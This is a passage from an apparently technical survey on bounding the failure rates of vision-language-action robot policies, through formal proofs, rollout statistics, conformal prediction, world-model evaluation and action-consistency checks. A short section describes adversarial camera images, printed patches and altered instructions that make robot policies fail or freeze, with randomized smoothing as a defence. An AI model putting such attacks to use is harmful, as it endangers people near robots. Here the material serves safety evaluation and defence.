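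The bound assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones, with the same controller, camera, lighting and distribution of starting states. In these tests, the "real" system was a simulation. The 95% is also an average over starting states. If those states are spread evenly across the CartPole region's 3,600 cells, the error could exceed $\Delta$ on every run that starts in 180 of them.

A more basic objection is that the recorded runs are complete runs of the real system, so counting the failures among them would already bound the failure rate, without an image model or a proof. Unlike a count, the proof shows which starting cells are doubtful and can reuse the same $\Delta$ for a different goal region. The current version of the paper claims its results only for the model and leaves the transfer to the real system for future work.

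### Perception as a bounded error

A proof can also do without an image model. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume that the perception system reports the true state plus an error,

$$\hat x = x + e, \qquad |e_i| \le \bar e_i$$

and that an adversary chooses $e$ at every moment. PACS makes a similar allowance when it adds measurement error to the position of a person's hand.

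Their method computes a safety margin for every point on a grid of states. If $\ell(x)$ is the distance from the aircraft to the runway's edge, the margin is the smallest distance that any sequence of errors can bring about before the end time $T$:

$$V(x,t) = \min_{e(\cdot)} \; \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} \ell\big(x(\tau)\big)$$

The computation runs backwards from $T$, using the most harmful error at each grid point. A positive margin means no error within the bounds can push the aircraft off the runway. The method avoids the wrapping effect because it doesn't repeatedly enclose sets in boxes. In a test with a wheeled rover, the set-based tool NNV marked states as possibly unsafe over a volume 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as this method did.

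For the taxiing aircraft, Lin and colleagues took the bounds $\bar e_i$ from the perception network's errors on test images. The controller they tested was safe from its starting position with bounds wide enough to contain 99.68% of those errors, and each computation took at most two seconds. The controller was unsafe with bounds wide enough to contain 99.7%. They then varied its two steering gains and found settings that were safe with the 99.7% bounds.

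These percentages are for single images. If the controller uses one image a second, a 20-second run contains 20 images, and all their errors fall within the 99.68% bounds with probability

$$0.9968^{20} \approx 0.94$$

if they are independent. An error outside the bounds need not cause an accident, but the proof no longer covers that run.

The rover experiment also shows why random testing can miss perception failures. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each state with random errors, but still missed many states from which a worst-case sequence of errors leads to a collision. Random errors partly cancel out, but a network that misreads a shadow may err in the same direction for a whole run.

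Two limits prevent this method from being used on current robot arms. A grid with 101 values per variable has about a million points for three variables, but about $10^{28}$ for the 14 variables of a seven-joint arm. The method also needs an explicit state estimate with measurable error, which a vision-language-action model does not have.

### Comparison with the video models in robot policies

The image models in these proofs are far smaller than those that robot policies use to predict the future. For comparison, the last row of the table lists the image generator that supplies π0.7 with pictures of the near future.

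| Image model | Parameters | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|
| GAN for taxiing | 232,000 | 128 |
| Deterministic world model | about 31,000 | 9,216 |
| World model with sun altitude | 28,591 | 3,072 |
| Colour GAN for braking | 3.86 million | 3,072 |
| Image generator for π0.7 | 14 billion | 602,112 |

The generator for π0.7 has about 490,000 times as many parameters as the model that includes the sun's altitude, and each of its images contains 196 times as many numbers. The colour GAN is already close to the limit of what verification tools can handle. Cai and colleagues needed roughly 3,600 GPU-hours to decide most cells with it at ten commands a second. Akinwande and colleagues found that at 20 commands a second, the problem did not fit into the memory of an H100.

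The video model in a world action model also takes a different kind of input from the stand-ins, so a faster computer would not be enough for a proof. The stand-ins generate an image from a few state variables, so an analyst can start with a small box of state values. A video model predicts future images from the current camera image, so the proof would have to start with a set of possible images, which is what the stand-in was meant to supply.

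None of the controllers in these papers is generative. A generative policy's noise vector could in principle enter the composition the same way the image model's latents do. But the braking GAN has only four latents, while the running example has 112 noise values per call, or 336 if the analyst unrolls three calls. Fixing the noise would remove these dimensions, but the policy would still be just as large and would still switch abruptly between routes.

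Fresh noise would also inflate the measured error between trajectories. If the real robot passes the cup on the left and the model's robot passes it on the right, the recorded error is as large as the gap between the routes. When this happens in more than 5% of the pairs, $\Delta$ becomes that large too, and the enlarged set includes the cup. Using the same noise vectors in both runs would prevent most of these mismatches. Some would remain near the switch, where a slight error in a generated image is enough to change which side the robot takes.

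## Bounding failure rates from rollouts

The proofs described so far only cover networks far smaller than a policy with billions of parameters. Counting failures over many rollouts works for a policy of any size, because the number of rollouts needed depends on the failure rate to be ruled out, not on the network.

### How many clean rollouts a claim needs

Suppose the policy fails in each rollout with probability $p$, independently of the others. It completes $n$ rollouts without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. If this is at most 5%, a policy that bad would probably have failed at least once, so $n$ clean rollouts rule out the rate $p$ with 95% confidence. Solving for $n$ gives

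$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Failure rate ruled out | Clean rollouts | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 5.7 years |

If one rollout fails, the number needed to bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,740. The engineer has to choose the number of rollouts in advance, because restarting the count after every failure gives a bad policy more chances to pass by luck.

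Most published tests are much smaller and include failures. Suppose a policy succeeds in 88 of 100 rollouts. The 95% exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval excludes every failure rate at which the probability of 12 or more failures, or of 12 or fewer, is below 2.5%. This leaves failure rates from 6.4% to 20.0%, so the true success rate could be from 80.0% to 93.6%. If only the upper limit on the failure rate matters, the full 5% can go to that side, which lowers the limit to 18.7%.

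### Average cost and tail cost

Some properties are a matter of degree, such as how hard the gripper sets down a cup. For these, *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) assigns each rollout a numerical cost and bounds several summary statistics of the cost distribution without assuming its shape.

The value at risk is the level that a stated share of rollouts stay at or below. Suppose an engineer records the peak contact force in each of 299 rollouts. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of future rollouts will stay at or below the largest force recorded. If the 99% value at risk were higher than that force, all 299 measurements would have fallen below it, which has a probability of at most $0.99^{299}$, just under 5%.

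Bounds on averages need an upper limit on the cost, because a very rare but enormous cost could otherwise raise the average without showing up in the test. With $n$ rollouts and an allowed error probability $\delta$, the method removes a share

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the lowest results and replaces them with the upper limit. For 100 rollouts at 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 12.2%. If every rollout measured 10 newtons and the force can't exceed 100, the bound on the average is 21 newtons. The conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst 1% of rollouts, is harder still to bound. It takes about 15,000 rollouts before the method gives anything lower than the upper limit itself. In tests on simulated walking and swimming robots with 100 rollouts each, Vincent and colleagues found the two bounds on averages somewhat loose, and those on value at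 risk and failure probability quite tight.

Choosing the best of several policies weakens all these bounds, since the chosen policy may have scored best by chance. If each of $m$ bounds has an error probability of 5%, the bound for the chosen policy can be wrong with probability up to $1 - 0.95^m$, or 64% for 20 policies. Patil and colleagues' search for a good fixed noise vector, for example, chooses among 400 policies, because each vector defines a separate one. A vector that succeeds from all 50 starting states appears to have a failure rate below 5.8%, but correcting for the choice among 400 raises this bound to about 16%. Testing the chosen vector on fresh rollouts makes the correction unnecessary.

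### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds a measured quantity in the next rollout, such as how far the gripper strays from its planned path.

1. Choose a score for a whole rollout, here the largest deviation in centimetres.
2. Compute the score for $n$ held-out rollouts, which played no part in training the policy or designing the score. Take $n = 99$.
3. Sort the scores and pick number $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. For an error probability $\alpha$ of 5%, this is the 95th.
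4. Use that score as the limit for the next rollout.

If the new rollout comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks (ignoring ties). So there is a 95% probability that the score is among the lowest 95 and the deviation stays within the limit.

This 95% is an average over possible sets of 99 held-out rollouts. An unlucky set gives a limit that is too low, and that same limit applies to every later rollout. Vincent and colleagues quote a theorem that describes how much coverage varies between sets. The limit covers at least 95% of future rollouts for only about 55% of held-out sets, and for one set in twenty it covers less than about 91%. Using the 98th-lowest score as the limit instead of the 95th raises the share of sets with at least 95% coverage to 96%. Their bound on value at risk uses the same calculation.

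The argument about ranks requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the scores is equally probable. Independent rollouts under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive chunks within one rollout are not. An error in one chunk changes where the next one starts, so late chunks differ systematically from early ones. Vincent and colleagues, like much of the work they cite, therefore treat a whole trajectory as one sample.

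Feedback is also a problem if the robot acts on the limit. Suppose an engineer calibrates a limit on rollouts that ran to the end, then installs a filter that stops the arm whenever the deviation exceeds that limit. The 95% figure no longer applies, because the arm now restarts from positions that never appeared in the held-out rollouts.

New scenes break exchangeability more directly. Scores from a laboratory table in the morning are a poor guide to scores in a kitchen in the evening. Retraining the policy, cutting the sampler from ten steps to four, or changing the execution horizon also changes how the policy moves and therefore its scores. The binomial bounds are vulnerable to the same changes, so the engineer needs new held-out rollouts after each one.

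### Comparing two policies with fewer trials

A developer often only needs to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. With the usual statistical test, the developer sets the number of trials in advance and tests once. Adding trials after an unclear result and testing again is a form of p-hacking, because each extra test raises the probability of finding a difference by chance.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock et al., 2025) presents a test called STEP that lets the developer check the results after every pair of trials, one per policy. The developer sets a maximum number of trials per policy, say 50, and a 5% limit on the probability of wrongly declaring the new policy better. STEP spreads this 5% evenly over the pairs, 0.1% for each. Before the experiment starts, it computes which combinations of successes would justify stopping after each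 pair. It includes as many combinations as it can without exceeding the error probability allowed up to that point, even for the two equally good policies most likely to be mistaken for different ones.

The table shows the results on real robots.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials available per policy | Trials STEP used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late checkpoint | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
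| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Carrot on plate, more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | no decision |
| Carrot on plate, Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | no decision |

Other papers often count gaps of eight or nine points, like those in the last two rows, as progress after far fewer trials. Snyder and colleagues estimate that confirming the gaps in these rows would take a budget of about 500 trials per policy, if the measured rates are the true ones. They report that their test, STEP, needs up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential tests. Across three simulated tasks, STEP used 392 trials per policy, and the two alternatives used 554 and 578.

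STEP accepts only success or failure as a result, and it says which policy is better without bounding how often either one fails.

### Combining real and simulated rollouts

Simulated rollouts are easy to run in large numbers, but a bound computed from them applies only to the simulator. Vincent and colleagues show that if the real failure rate is at most $\alpha$ higher than the simulated one, adding $\alpha$ to the bound makes it valid for the real robot. With no failures in 2,995 simulated rollouts and an $\alpha$ of two percentage points, the bound is 2.1%. More simulated rollouts would not bring it below 2%, and checking whether two points is enough requires tests on the real robot.

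Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measure the simulator's bias as part of the test. Their method, SureSim, runs the policy in $n$ real scenes and in simulated copies of the same scenes, then adds $N$ scenes in simulation only. With $Y_i$ for the real score in scene $i$ and $f_i$ for the simulated one, the estimate is

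$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

Suppose the policy scores 80% over all the simulated scenes. In the paired scenes, it scores 82% in simulation and 70% on the robot. The correction is $-12$ points, so the estimated success rate on the robot is 68%. A confidence interval around this estimate is valid no matter how biased the simulator is, provided the scenes are independent draws from the same distribution.

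The interval is narrower than one from real trials alone only if $Y_i - f_i$ varies less than $Y_i$ does. If real and simulated scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y - f) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

so simulation helps only when $\rho$ exceeds 0.5. The experiments, with a Franka arm placing toy kitchen objects, fit this picture. For a diffusion policy with a correlation of 0.72, 60 paired evaluations and 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. On average over 100 random draws of the data, this saved more than 25% of the hardware evaluations that a test without simulation would have needed for the same width. For π0, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was just over 20%.

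When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest starting position for π0, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. More simulation does not fix this, because the uncertainty in the correction comes from the real trials. Even with the better correlation, the benefit levelled off within 5,000 simulated scenes.

The savings also required careful preparation. The team matched the cameras, table texture and random seeds, and averaged 20 simulated runs around each real starting position. For the diffusion policy, each real score averaged five runs, so 60 evaluations required 300 physical runs. The extra simulated objects came from a public library and only approximated the real ones, which weakens the assumption that all scenes share one distribution.

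The method is less useful for rare failures. Even if 60 real trials contain no failures, the policy could fail nearly 5% of the time in ways the simulator misses entirely.

### World models as simulators

Building a physics simulator for each new scene takes a lot of work. A world model can instead start from one camera image. The policy reads the image and outputs an action chunk, the world model generates the images that should follow, and the policy reads those. At the end, a person or a vision-language model judges whether the generated video shows the policy succeeding.

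Published results mostly support using such models to rank policies. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its model preserved the ranking of policies and imitated arm movements well, but had difficulty with realistic object interaction. *WorldEval* (2025) reports a strong correlation with real performance, based on over 1,000 real trials. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.953 with a physics simulator, for checkpoints of one policy on one lifting task.

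A high correlation between predicted and actual success rates does not rule out a large bias. A model that adds 10 percentage points to every policy's success rate still has a correlation of 1. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes this kind of error in a baseline model, which generated successful endings for grasps that had failed. Training the model to follow the actions more closely cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks easier than they were on the real robot, although that comparison used only five real rollouts per task and policy.

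The bias can also go the other way. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares eight versions of OpenVLA-OFT in the LIBERO simulator and in two world models, from the same 300 starting states. The paper's own model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points and a maximum of 7.0. The other model underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. Even the average error of 2.8 points is 28 times the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 that a safety claim might require.

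Realistic pictures are a poor guide to which video model to trust. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven video models by joining 324,000 generated segments into runs of 20 to 30 segments and comparing them with real executions. Whether the video kept following the robot's actions over a long run mattered most. The judge that scores the videos can also be wrong. *WorldEval* used Google's Gemini 2.0 as its judge, but *RLVR-World* (2025) reports that automatic judging was unreliable and used human judges instead.

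The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a new policy that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. Even a world model that ranks policies correctly may not be able to replace the physics simulator in SureSim, which needs simulated and real results to agree scene by scene. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) concludes that models can preserve rankings and still be of little use for correcting estimates, though it did not test robots.

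### Inputs chosen to cause failure

All these bounds assume that scenes are drawn at random. Suppose one camera image in a billion makes the policy swing the arm at a person. Three thousand random rollouts would almost certainly miss it, and the bound of 1 in 1,000 would still be correct. But someone who can compute that image and show it to the camera could cause the failure every time.

Researchers have found such inputs for vision-language-action policies. Besides the printed patches and altered instructions mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues describe attacks that make the robot freeze. They identify the visual encoder as the component most vulnerable to altered images. Developers usually take this encoder from a public model with little change, so an attacker may be able to use the public model to develop an attack.

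Researchers have also made diffusion policies fail with small, computed changes to the camera images. Drawing fresh noise for each chunk offers limited protection, because an attacker can search for a change that works for most draws.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against small image changes without analysing the network. It was developed for classifiers. The program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, runs the classifier on many noisy copies and returns the most frequent answer. If one answer has probability $p$ under this noise, changing the original image by a total distance $d$ leaves it with probability at least

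$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $d$ is the square root of the summed squared changes. The answer keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, so the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.326 = 0.58$, for pixel values between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, the certificate covers a change of

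$$\frac{0.58}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0015$$

per value, or less than half of one brightness level out of 255. It does not cover a printed patch. Changing a square of 20 by 20 pixels by 0.5 in each colour is a total distance of 17, about 30 times the radius.

The program also has to estimate $p$, which is the same problem as bounding a failure rate from clean rollouts. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99, it needs 299 noisy copies that all give the same answer. At ScaleVLA's 216 milliseconds per chunk, running the copies one after another would take 65 seconds for a single camera image.

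An action chunk is a list of numbers, so there is usually no most frequent answer to return. Returning the average instead can make the smoothed policy stable but wrong, because if the noisy copies are split between the two routes, the average again goes through the cup. Taking the median of each number separately can also fail, because it may combine parts of different routes.

Smoothing works better if the policy adds noise to the image once and executes the single chunk it then samples, as in Block and colleagues' method. Each chunk keeps to one route, and the guarantee applies to the probability of an unsafe chunk. If that probability is $q$ for the original image, it is at most

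$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) + d/\sigma\big)$$

for any image within distance $d$. With $q = 0.1\%$ and $d = \sigma = 0.25$, an attacker can raise it to at most 1.8%. That is a real limit for one chunk, but an attacker who alters the image at all 50 calls of a 20-second run could still cause a failure in more than half of the runs. The policy must also work with noise of this strength, a standard deviation of about 64 brightness levels, which can hide the edge of a cup.

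## Testing whether a predicted future follows from the actions

A program could check a world action model's predicted future for a collision or a dropped cup before the robot moves. This works only if the predicted images depend on the action chunk the robot will execute. Some world models that researchers use as simulators showed successful endings for grasps that had failed, and a policy's own predicted future can be wrong in the same way.

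Suppose a chunk closes the gripper 3 cm to the left of a cup and then lifts. A correct video shows the empty gripper rising and the cup still on the table. A generated video can look sharp and realistic but still be wrong. It may show the arm going straight to the cup, which does not match the action. It may show the arm in the right place but the cup jumping sideways into the gripper, which breaks physics. Or it may show the same smooth lift for every chunk, because nearly every training video ended with one.

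*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 configurations of robot world models for these faults. It checks physics first, because a video in which the cup melts or disappears can't show whether the model followed the action. It found that a video's appearance was a poor guide to whether it followed the action, and that larger models did not reliably follow actions better than smaller ones.

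### Success after an action that should fail

The hardest test in MiraBench starts from a command sequence that completes the task and alters it so that it should fail. The starting image stays the same. The alterations imitate six common faults: too little grip force, early release, slipping while carrying, unsteady contact, a tilted wrist and overshooting the object. Yang and colleagues define a model's optimism bias as

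$$\mathrm{OB} = P(\text{the video shows success} \mid \text{the commands should fail})$$

and report that the bias is pervasive in current models.

Their explanation is that training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In their account, the probability of a video is roughly the product of two factors: how common such a video is for the starting image, and how well it fits the actions. Suppose 95% of training runs from similar scenes succeed, and the altered commands fit a failure five times as well as a success. The model then shows success with probability

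$$\frac{0.95 \times 1}{0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 5} \approx 0.79$$

Predicting success for a chunk that fails is a bad error for a safety check, because those are the chunks it needs to catch. Suppose 10% of chunks fail, and the predicted video shows success for 70% of the failing chunks and 95% of the working ones. Of the chunks whose video shows success, 7.6% still fail, so the check has reduced the failure rate from 10% by only about a quarter.

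A model that always showed failure would have no optimism bias, but the benchmark also generates a video for the unaltered commands, which would expose such a model. A greater weakness is that the benchmark takes the "correct" outcome from the design of the alteration. A slightly weaker grip may still hold a light object, so a video of a successful lift would be right.

### Replaying the same commands

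A simulator can supply the correct outcome. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) replay every command sequence in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, and compare the result with the video the world model generated. Their test, WorldEcho, has 1,750 command sequences from 50 tasks. Some are taken unchanged from expert demonstrations. The others are demonstrated commands run from a different starting state, demonstrated commands with small changes, commands from a trained policy, and commands drawn from everything the arms can feasibly do.

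A network estimates the position and orientation of both grippers in each frame of a video and its replay. On the simulator's own videos, its estimates were off by 3.3 mm and 1.4 degrees on average. An algorithm then matches the gripper paths from the video and the replay, allowing one to run ahead of the other, and averages the remaining difference. Videos that fail a visual check, for instance because an arm blurs or disappears, receive a fixed penalty of 0.3 metres instead.

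All six models that had learned only from expert demonstrations did worse on the other commands. Their path error, which combines position and orientation, rose by 1.0 to 3.5 cm, and the share of visually broken videos rose by 3.5 to 7.2 percentage points. A policy most needs checking when it has drifted away from its demonstrations, and an extra error of 3 cm is enough to make a missed grasp look successful in the video.

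Training on a broader range of commands reduced the average path error for all six models. For LingBot-VA, a world action model, the error fell from 4.7 to 3.4 cm.

WorldEcho measures only how the grippers move, so its path error does not change if the video shows a cup following an empty gripper upwards. Because its timing is flexible, it also does not penalize a video in which the gripper arrives half a second late, a delay that would matter near a moving hand.

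### Pixel distance and latent distance

Subtracting one image from the other is simpler than estimating gripper positions, but harmless changes can again produce a larger error than a misplaced gripper. Suppose the gripper covers 40 by 40 pixels of a 448-by-448 image. If the video shows it somewhere else entirely, about 1.6% of the pixels are wrong, counting both its true position and the one shown. If each of those pixels is off by half the brightness range, the mean squared error is $0.016 \times 0.5^2 = 0.004$. Raising the brightness of the whole image by 7% of that range gives a larger error, $0.07^2 \approx 0.005$, although nothing has moved.

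Pixel scores can still be informative when averaged over many videos. Chen and colleagues also report PSNR, a standard score based on mean squared pixel error, for the 14 trained models in their main comparison. PSNR ranks the models in almost the same order as path error does, with a rank correlation of about 0.97. This is compatible with MiraBench's warning about appearance, because PSNR compares each video with the correct one, while a judgment of how realistic a video looks does not. But pixel scores can be wrong about whether a particular change improves a model. In a smaller experiment on ten tasks, broader training data cut the path error from 3.1 to 2.0 cm while PSNR got slightly worse.

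Video models usually work on latents, which are smaller arrays of numbers that an encoder computes from each image. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, compare predicted latents with the latents of the image that the camera records after the robot has executed the actions. Their score, which they call action-state consistency, is

$$c_t = \exp\big(-\alpha \, d(o_{t+\Delta}, \hat o_{t+\Delta})\big)$$

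where $\hat o_{t+\Delta}$ is the prediction for $\Delta$ steps ahead, $o_{t+\Delta}$ is the recorded image, $d$ is the mean squared difference between their latents, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a distance of 2 scores 0.82.

Latents are less sensitive than pixels to small variations in the image, but the average still runs over the whole picture, so a static background can outweigh a misplaced gripper. If the encoder discards a detail, such as a 3 mm gap between a finger and the cup, that detail is missing from both sides of the comparison. Latent distance also has no physical unit, so nobody can convert a tolerance of 2 cm into a threshold for the score. Ruan and colleagues use the score only to rank runs.

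Squared distance also favors averaged predictions, whether it is measured between latents or pixels. If a cup is equally likely to tip over or stay upright, predicting the average of the two outcomes' latents gives half the expected squared error of predicting either outcome.

### What action-state consistency predicts

Ruan and colleagues tested the score in simulation on two world action models. Cosmos-Policy, which generates images and actions together, ran on RoboCasa, a set of 24 kitchen tasks for one arm. LingBot-VA, which infers its actions from predicted images, ran on RoboTwin 2.0. Since some tasks are easier to predict than others, they expressed each run's score relative to other runs of the same task. Successful runs scored higher than failed ones by 0.76 standard deviations for Cosmos-Policy and 0.99 for LingBot-VA.

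They also measured how well the score separates successes from failures, using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA, but these figures are inflated because they include only tasks where successful runs already had the higher average score. With all tasks pooled, the average scores of successes and failures differed by 0.76 and 0.99 standard deviations, which would correspond to AUCs of about 0.70 and 0.76 if both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread.

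On the omitted tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed runs could score higher than successful ones. In many of these failures the robot had stalled, and the model accurately predicted a nearly motionless scene. Ruan and colleagues call this background collapse. They often saw it when the policy stopped acting before finishing the task, or when the object had left the camera's view.

The problem extends beyond stalled runs. For both models, scores tended to be lower when the scene changed more, with correlations of −0.47 for Cosmos-Policy and −0.35 for LingBot-VA. A robot that successfully moves several objects can therefore score lower than one that does nothing.

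One possible correction is to compare each prediction's error with the error of forecasting no change. Suppose the latents of a stalled scene change by 0.05 and the prediction misses by 0.04. The score is 0.996, but the error is only 20% smaller than that of the no-change forecast. If the latents change by 4 and the prediction misses by 1, the score falls to 0.90, even though the error is 75% smaller than that of the no-change forecast.

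### Choosing the future closest to the consensus

The consistency score requires an image taken after the action, so a robot could compute it partway through a chunk but could not use it to approve the chunk in advance. To choose between chunks before execution, Ruan and colleagues sample eight candidates, each with its own actions and predicted future. They average the eight predicted latents and execute the candidate whose predicted future is closest to the average. The table compares this method with other ways of using the same candidates.

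| Selection method | Cosmos-Policy on RoboCasa | LingBot-VA on RoboTwin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 66.6% | 90.2% |
| Future closest to the consensus | 67.3% | 93.0% |
| Highest success estimate from the model itself | 67.4% | – |
| Execute every candidate, keep the best-predicted one | 68.0% | – |
| Weighted average of all candidates' actions | 64.9% | 86.4% |

The gain on RoboCasa is about eight extra successes in 1,200 runs, which chance could easily produce. The gain on RoboTwin is about 14 extra successes in 500 runs. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine.

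Executing every candidate requires resetting the simulator to the same state each time, so a real robot can't do it. In simulation, it shows how much a policy could gain from knowing which prediction was the most accurate, which was only 1.4 percentage points. The gain may be small partly because an accurate prediction of a failed grasp also scores well.

Ruan and colleagues explain that averaging the candidates' actions did worse than no selection because it can blend different ways of doing the task. Executing a single candidate avoids this, but the consensus used to choose it is still an average of futures. Suppose the cup is at 0, four futures pass it at −1.2, −1, −1 and −0.8, and four pass it at 0.8, 1, 1 and 1.2. The average is 0, so the closest candidates are the two that pass nearest the cup. Distances between latents may not match distances in space, but a method that averages over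 several routes can favour the riskiest version of each.

### Inferring the actions from the video

*EVO-WAM* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks, without moving a robot, whether a generated video matches the actions generated with it. A separately trained inverse dynamics model estimates the commands from the video. If the estimates differ too much from the policy's commands, the program discards the rollout.

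The check is used to select training data. The policy generates complete runs of tasks it has not learned, feeding its predicted images back in as observations. A vision-language model picks out the runs whose video shows the task completed, and the inverse dynamics model removes those whose actions don't match the video. The policy then trains on the remaining runs, and the cycle repeats four times.

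The method raised the success rate of Cosmos3, a world action model from Nvidia, from 26.9% to 68.0% on seven new RoboTwin tasks. Without the action check, the success rate was only 43.7%. Replaying the actions in a simulator instead of using the inverse dynamics model gave a success rate of 72.7%. On a real arm, success on three new tasks rose from 20.0% to 76.7%, with ten trials per task.

A rejected rollout of a task to place a stapler on a scale shows the kind of error the check can catch. In the generated video, the stapler reached the scale, and the vision-language model accepted the result. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the actions in the simulator, the gripper moved towards the scale but left the stapler on the table. The inverse dynamics model had rejected the rollout because the difference in commands was about 50% above the threshold.

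They also replayed the actions of 700 generated rollouts to measure how reliable the check is. The vision-language model had accepted 197 of them.

| Video and actions | Task completed in replay | Task failed in replay |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 92 | 15 |
| Disagree | 42 | 48 |

Of all 197, 32% failed in replay. Of those that passed the action check, 14% failed, though the simulator's physics may have caused a few failures. Agreement is therefore useful evidence, but far too weak to support a safety claim.

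The check also rejected 42 of the 134 successful rollouts. This matters little when selecting training data, because the policy can generate more rollouts. But a robot that refused to act whenever the check found a disagreement would lose nearly a third of its successful attempts.

### Errors that the future and the actions share

A more basic objection is that one network computes both the future and the actions from the same camera image, so a single mistake can affect both. Suppose the network's estimate of the cup's position is off by 3 cm. The video shows the gripper closing on a cup in the wrong place, and the chunk sends the gripper there. The video and the chunk agree, but the real gripper misses the cup.

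Comparing more candidates doesn't help. Let $x$ be the cup's true position along a line, and let candidate $i$ place it at $x + b + e_i$, where $b$ is the error that all the candidates share and $e_i$ is its own error, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the individual errors are independent, the average of $N$ candidates has expected squared error

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

With $b = 3$ cm and $\sigma = 2$ cm, averaging eight candidates reduces the typical error from 3.6 to 3.1 cm, and adding more candidates can't reduce it below 3 cm. The shared error doesn't affect the consensus score because $b$ cancels in the distance from candidate $i$ to the average, $|e_i - \bar e|$, where $\bar e$ is the mean of the individual errors.

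Ruan and colleagues justify their method by assuming that the average is closer to the true future than any individual prediction, because averaging reduces individual errors. In the example, the average is closer than a typical prediction, but it does not show that all eight predictions are wrong. The eight candidates also have different actions, so there is no single true future for their average to approximate.

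A separate inverse dynamics model is more independent, though in the RoboTwin experiments it was trained on the same 43 tasks as the policy. It also takes the generated video as input, so it cannot detect when the video shows an object, such as a cup, in the wrong place. For a two-stage policy like LingBot-VA, some agreement between images and actions results from the design.

Agreement with the finished video may also reveal little about how the policy chose its actions. In the study that led to Simple-WAM, Zhou and colleagues took a policy trained to generate clean future images and stopped its video network after the first of ten steps. Running the remaining nine steps improved success by at most 1.8 percentage points on a group of LIBERO tasks. A mistake in those later steps could therefore spoil the predicted images but barely affect the action chunk.

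Checking that the predicted future agrees with the actions also can't reveal that a policy is pursuing the wrong goal. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. LingBot-VA still went for the original object in 96% of trials and for the newly named one in 2%. If its predicted images also show the arm picking up the original object, they match both the actions and the outcome.

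The table shows which of these errors each comparison can catch.

| Error | Comparing candidates' futures | Inferring commands from the video | Replay with correct object positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video shows a different arm motion from the chunk | Caught only if other candidates differ | Caught if the difference is large | Caught |
| Network misjudges the cup's position | Missed if all candidates share it | Missed | Caught |
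| Video shows a slipping grasp as secure | Missed if all candidates share it | Missed if the commands match | Caught if the comparison includes objects |
| Policy goes for the wrong object | Missed if all candidates share it | Missed | Missed without a check of the goal |

Despite this objection, disagreement between the predicted video and the action chunk can still reveal errors. If the video shows the arm passing the cup on the left and the chunk moves the arm past it on the right, at least one of them is wrong, however much they have in common, but the disagreement does not identify which. In the EVO-WAM test, almost half of the rollouts that failed the action check completed the task anyway, so the error may have been in the video or the inverse dynamics model rather than in the actions.

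In one test, agreement between a policy's predictions roughly tripled the odds of success, from 2.1 to 6.1. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable trigger for drawing another chunk or slowing down, provided the robot can tolerate the false alarms. To catch errors that the predictions share, a program needs information from outside the policy, such as object positions from a separate sensor.

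## Deciding during execution whether to trust the rest of a chunk

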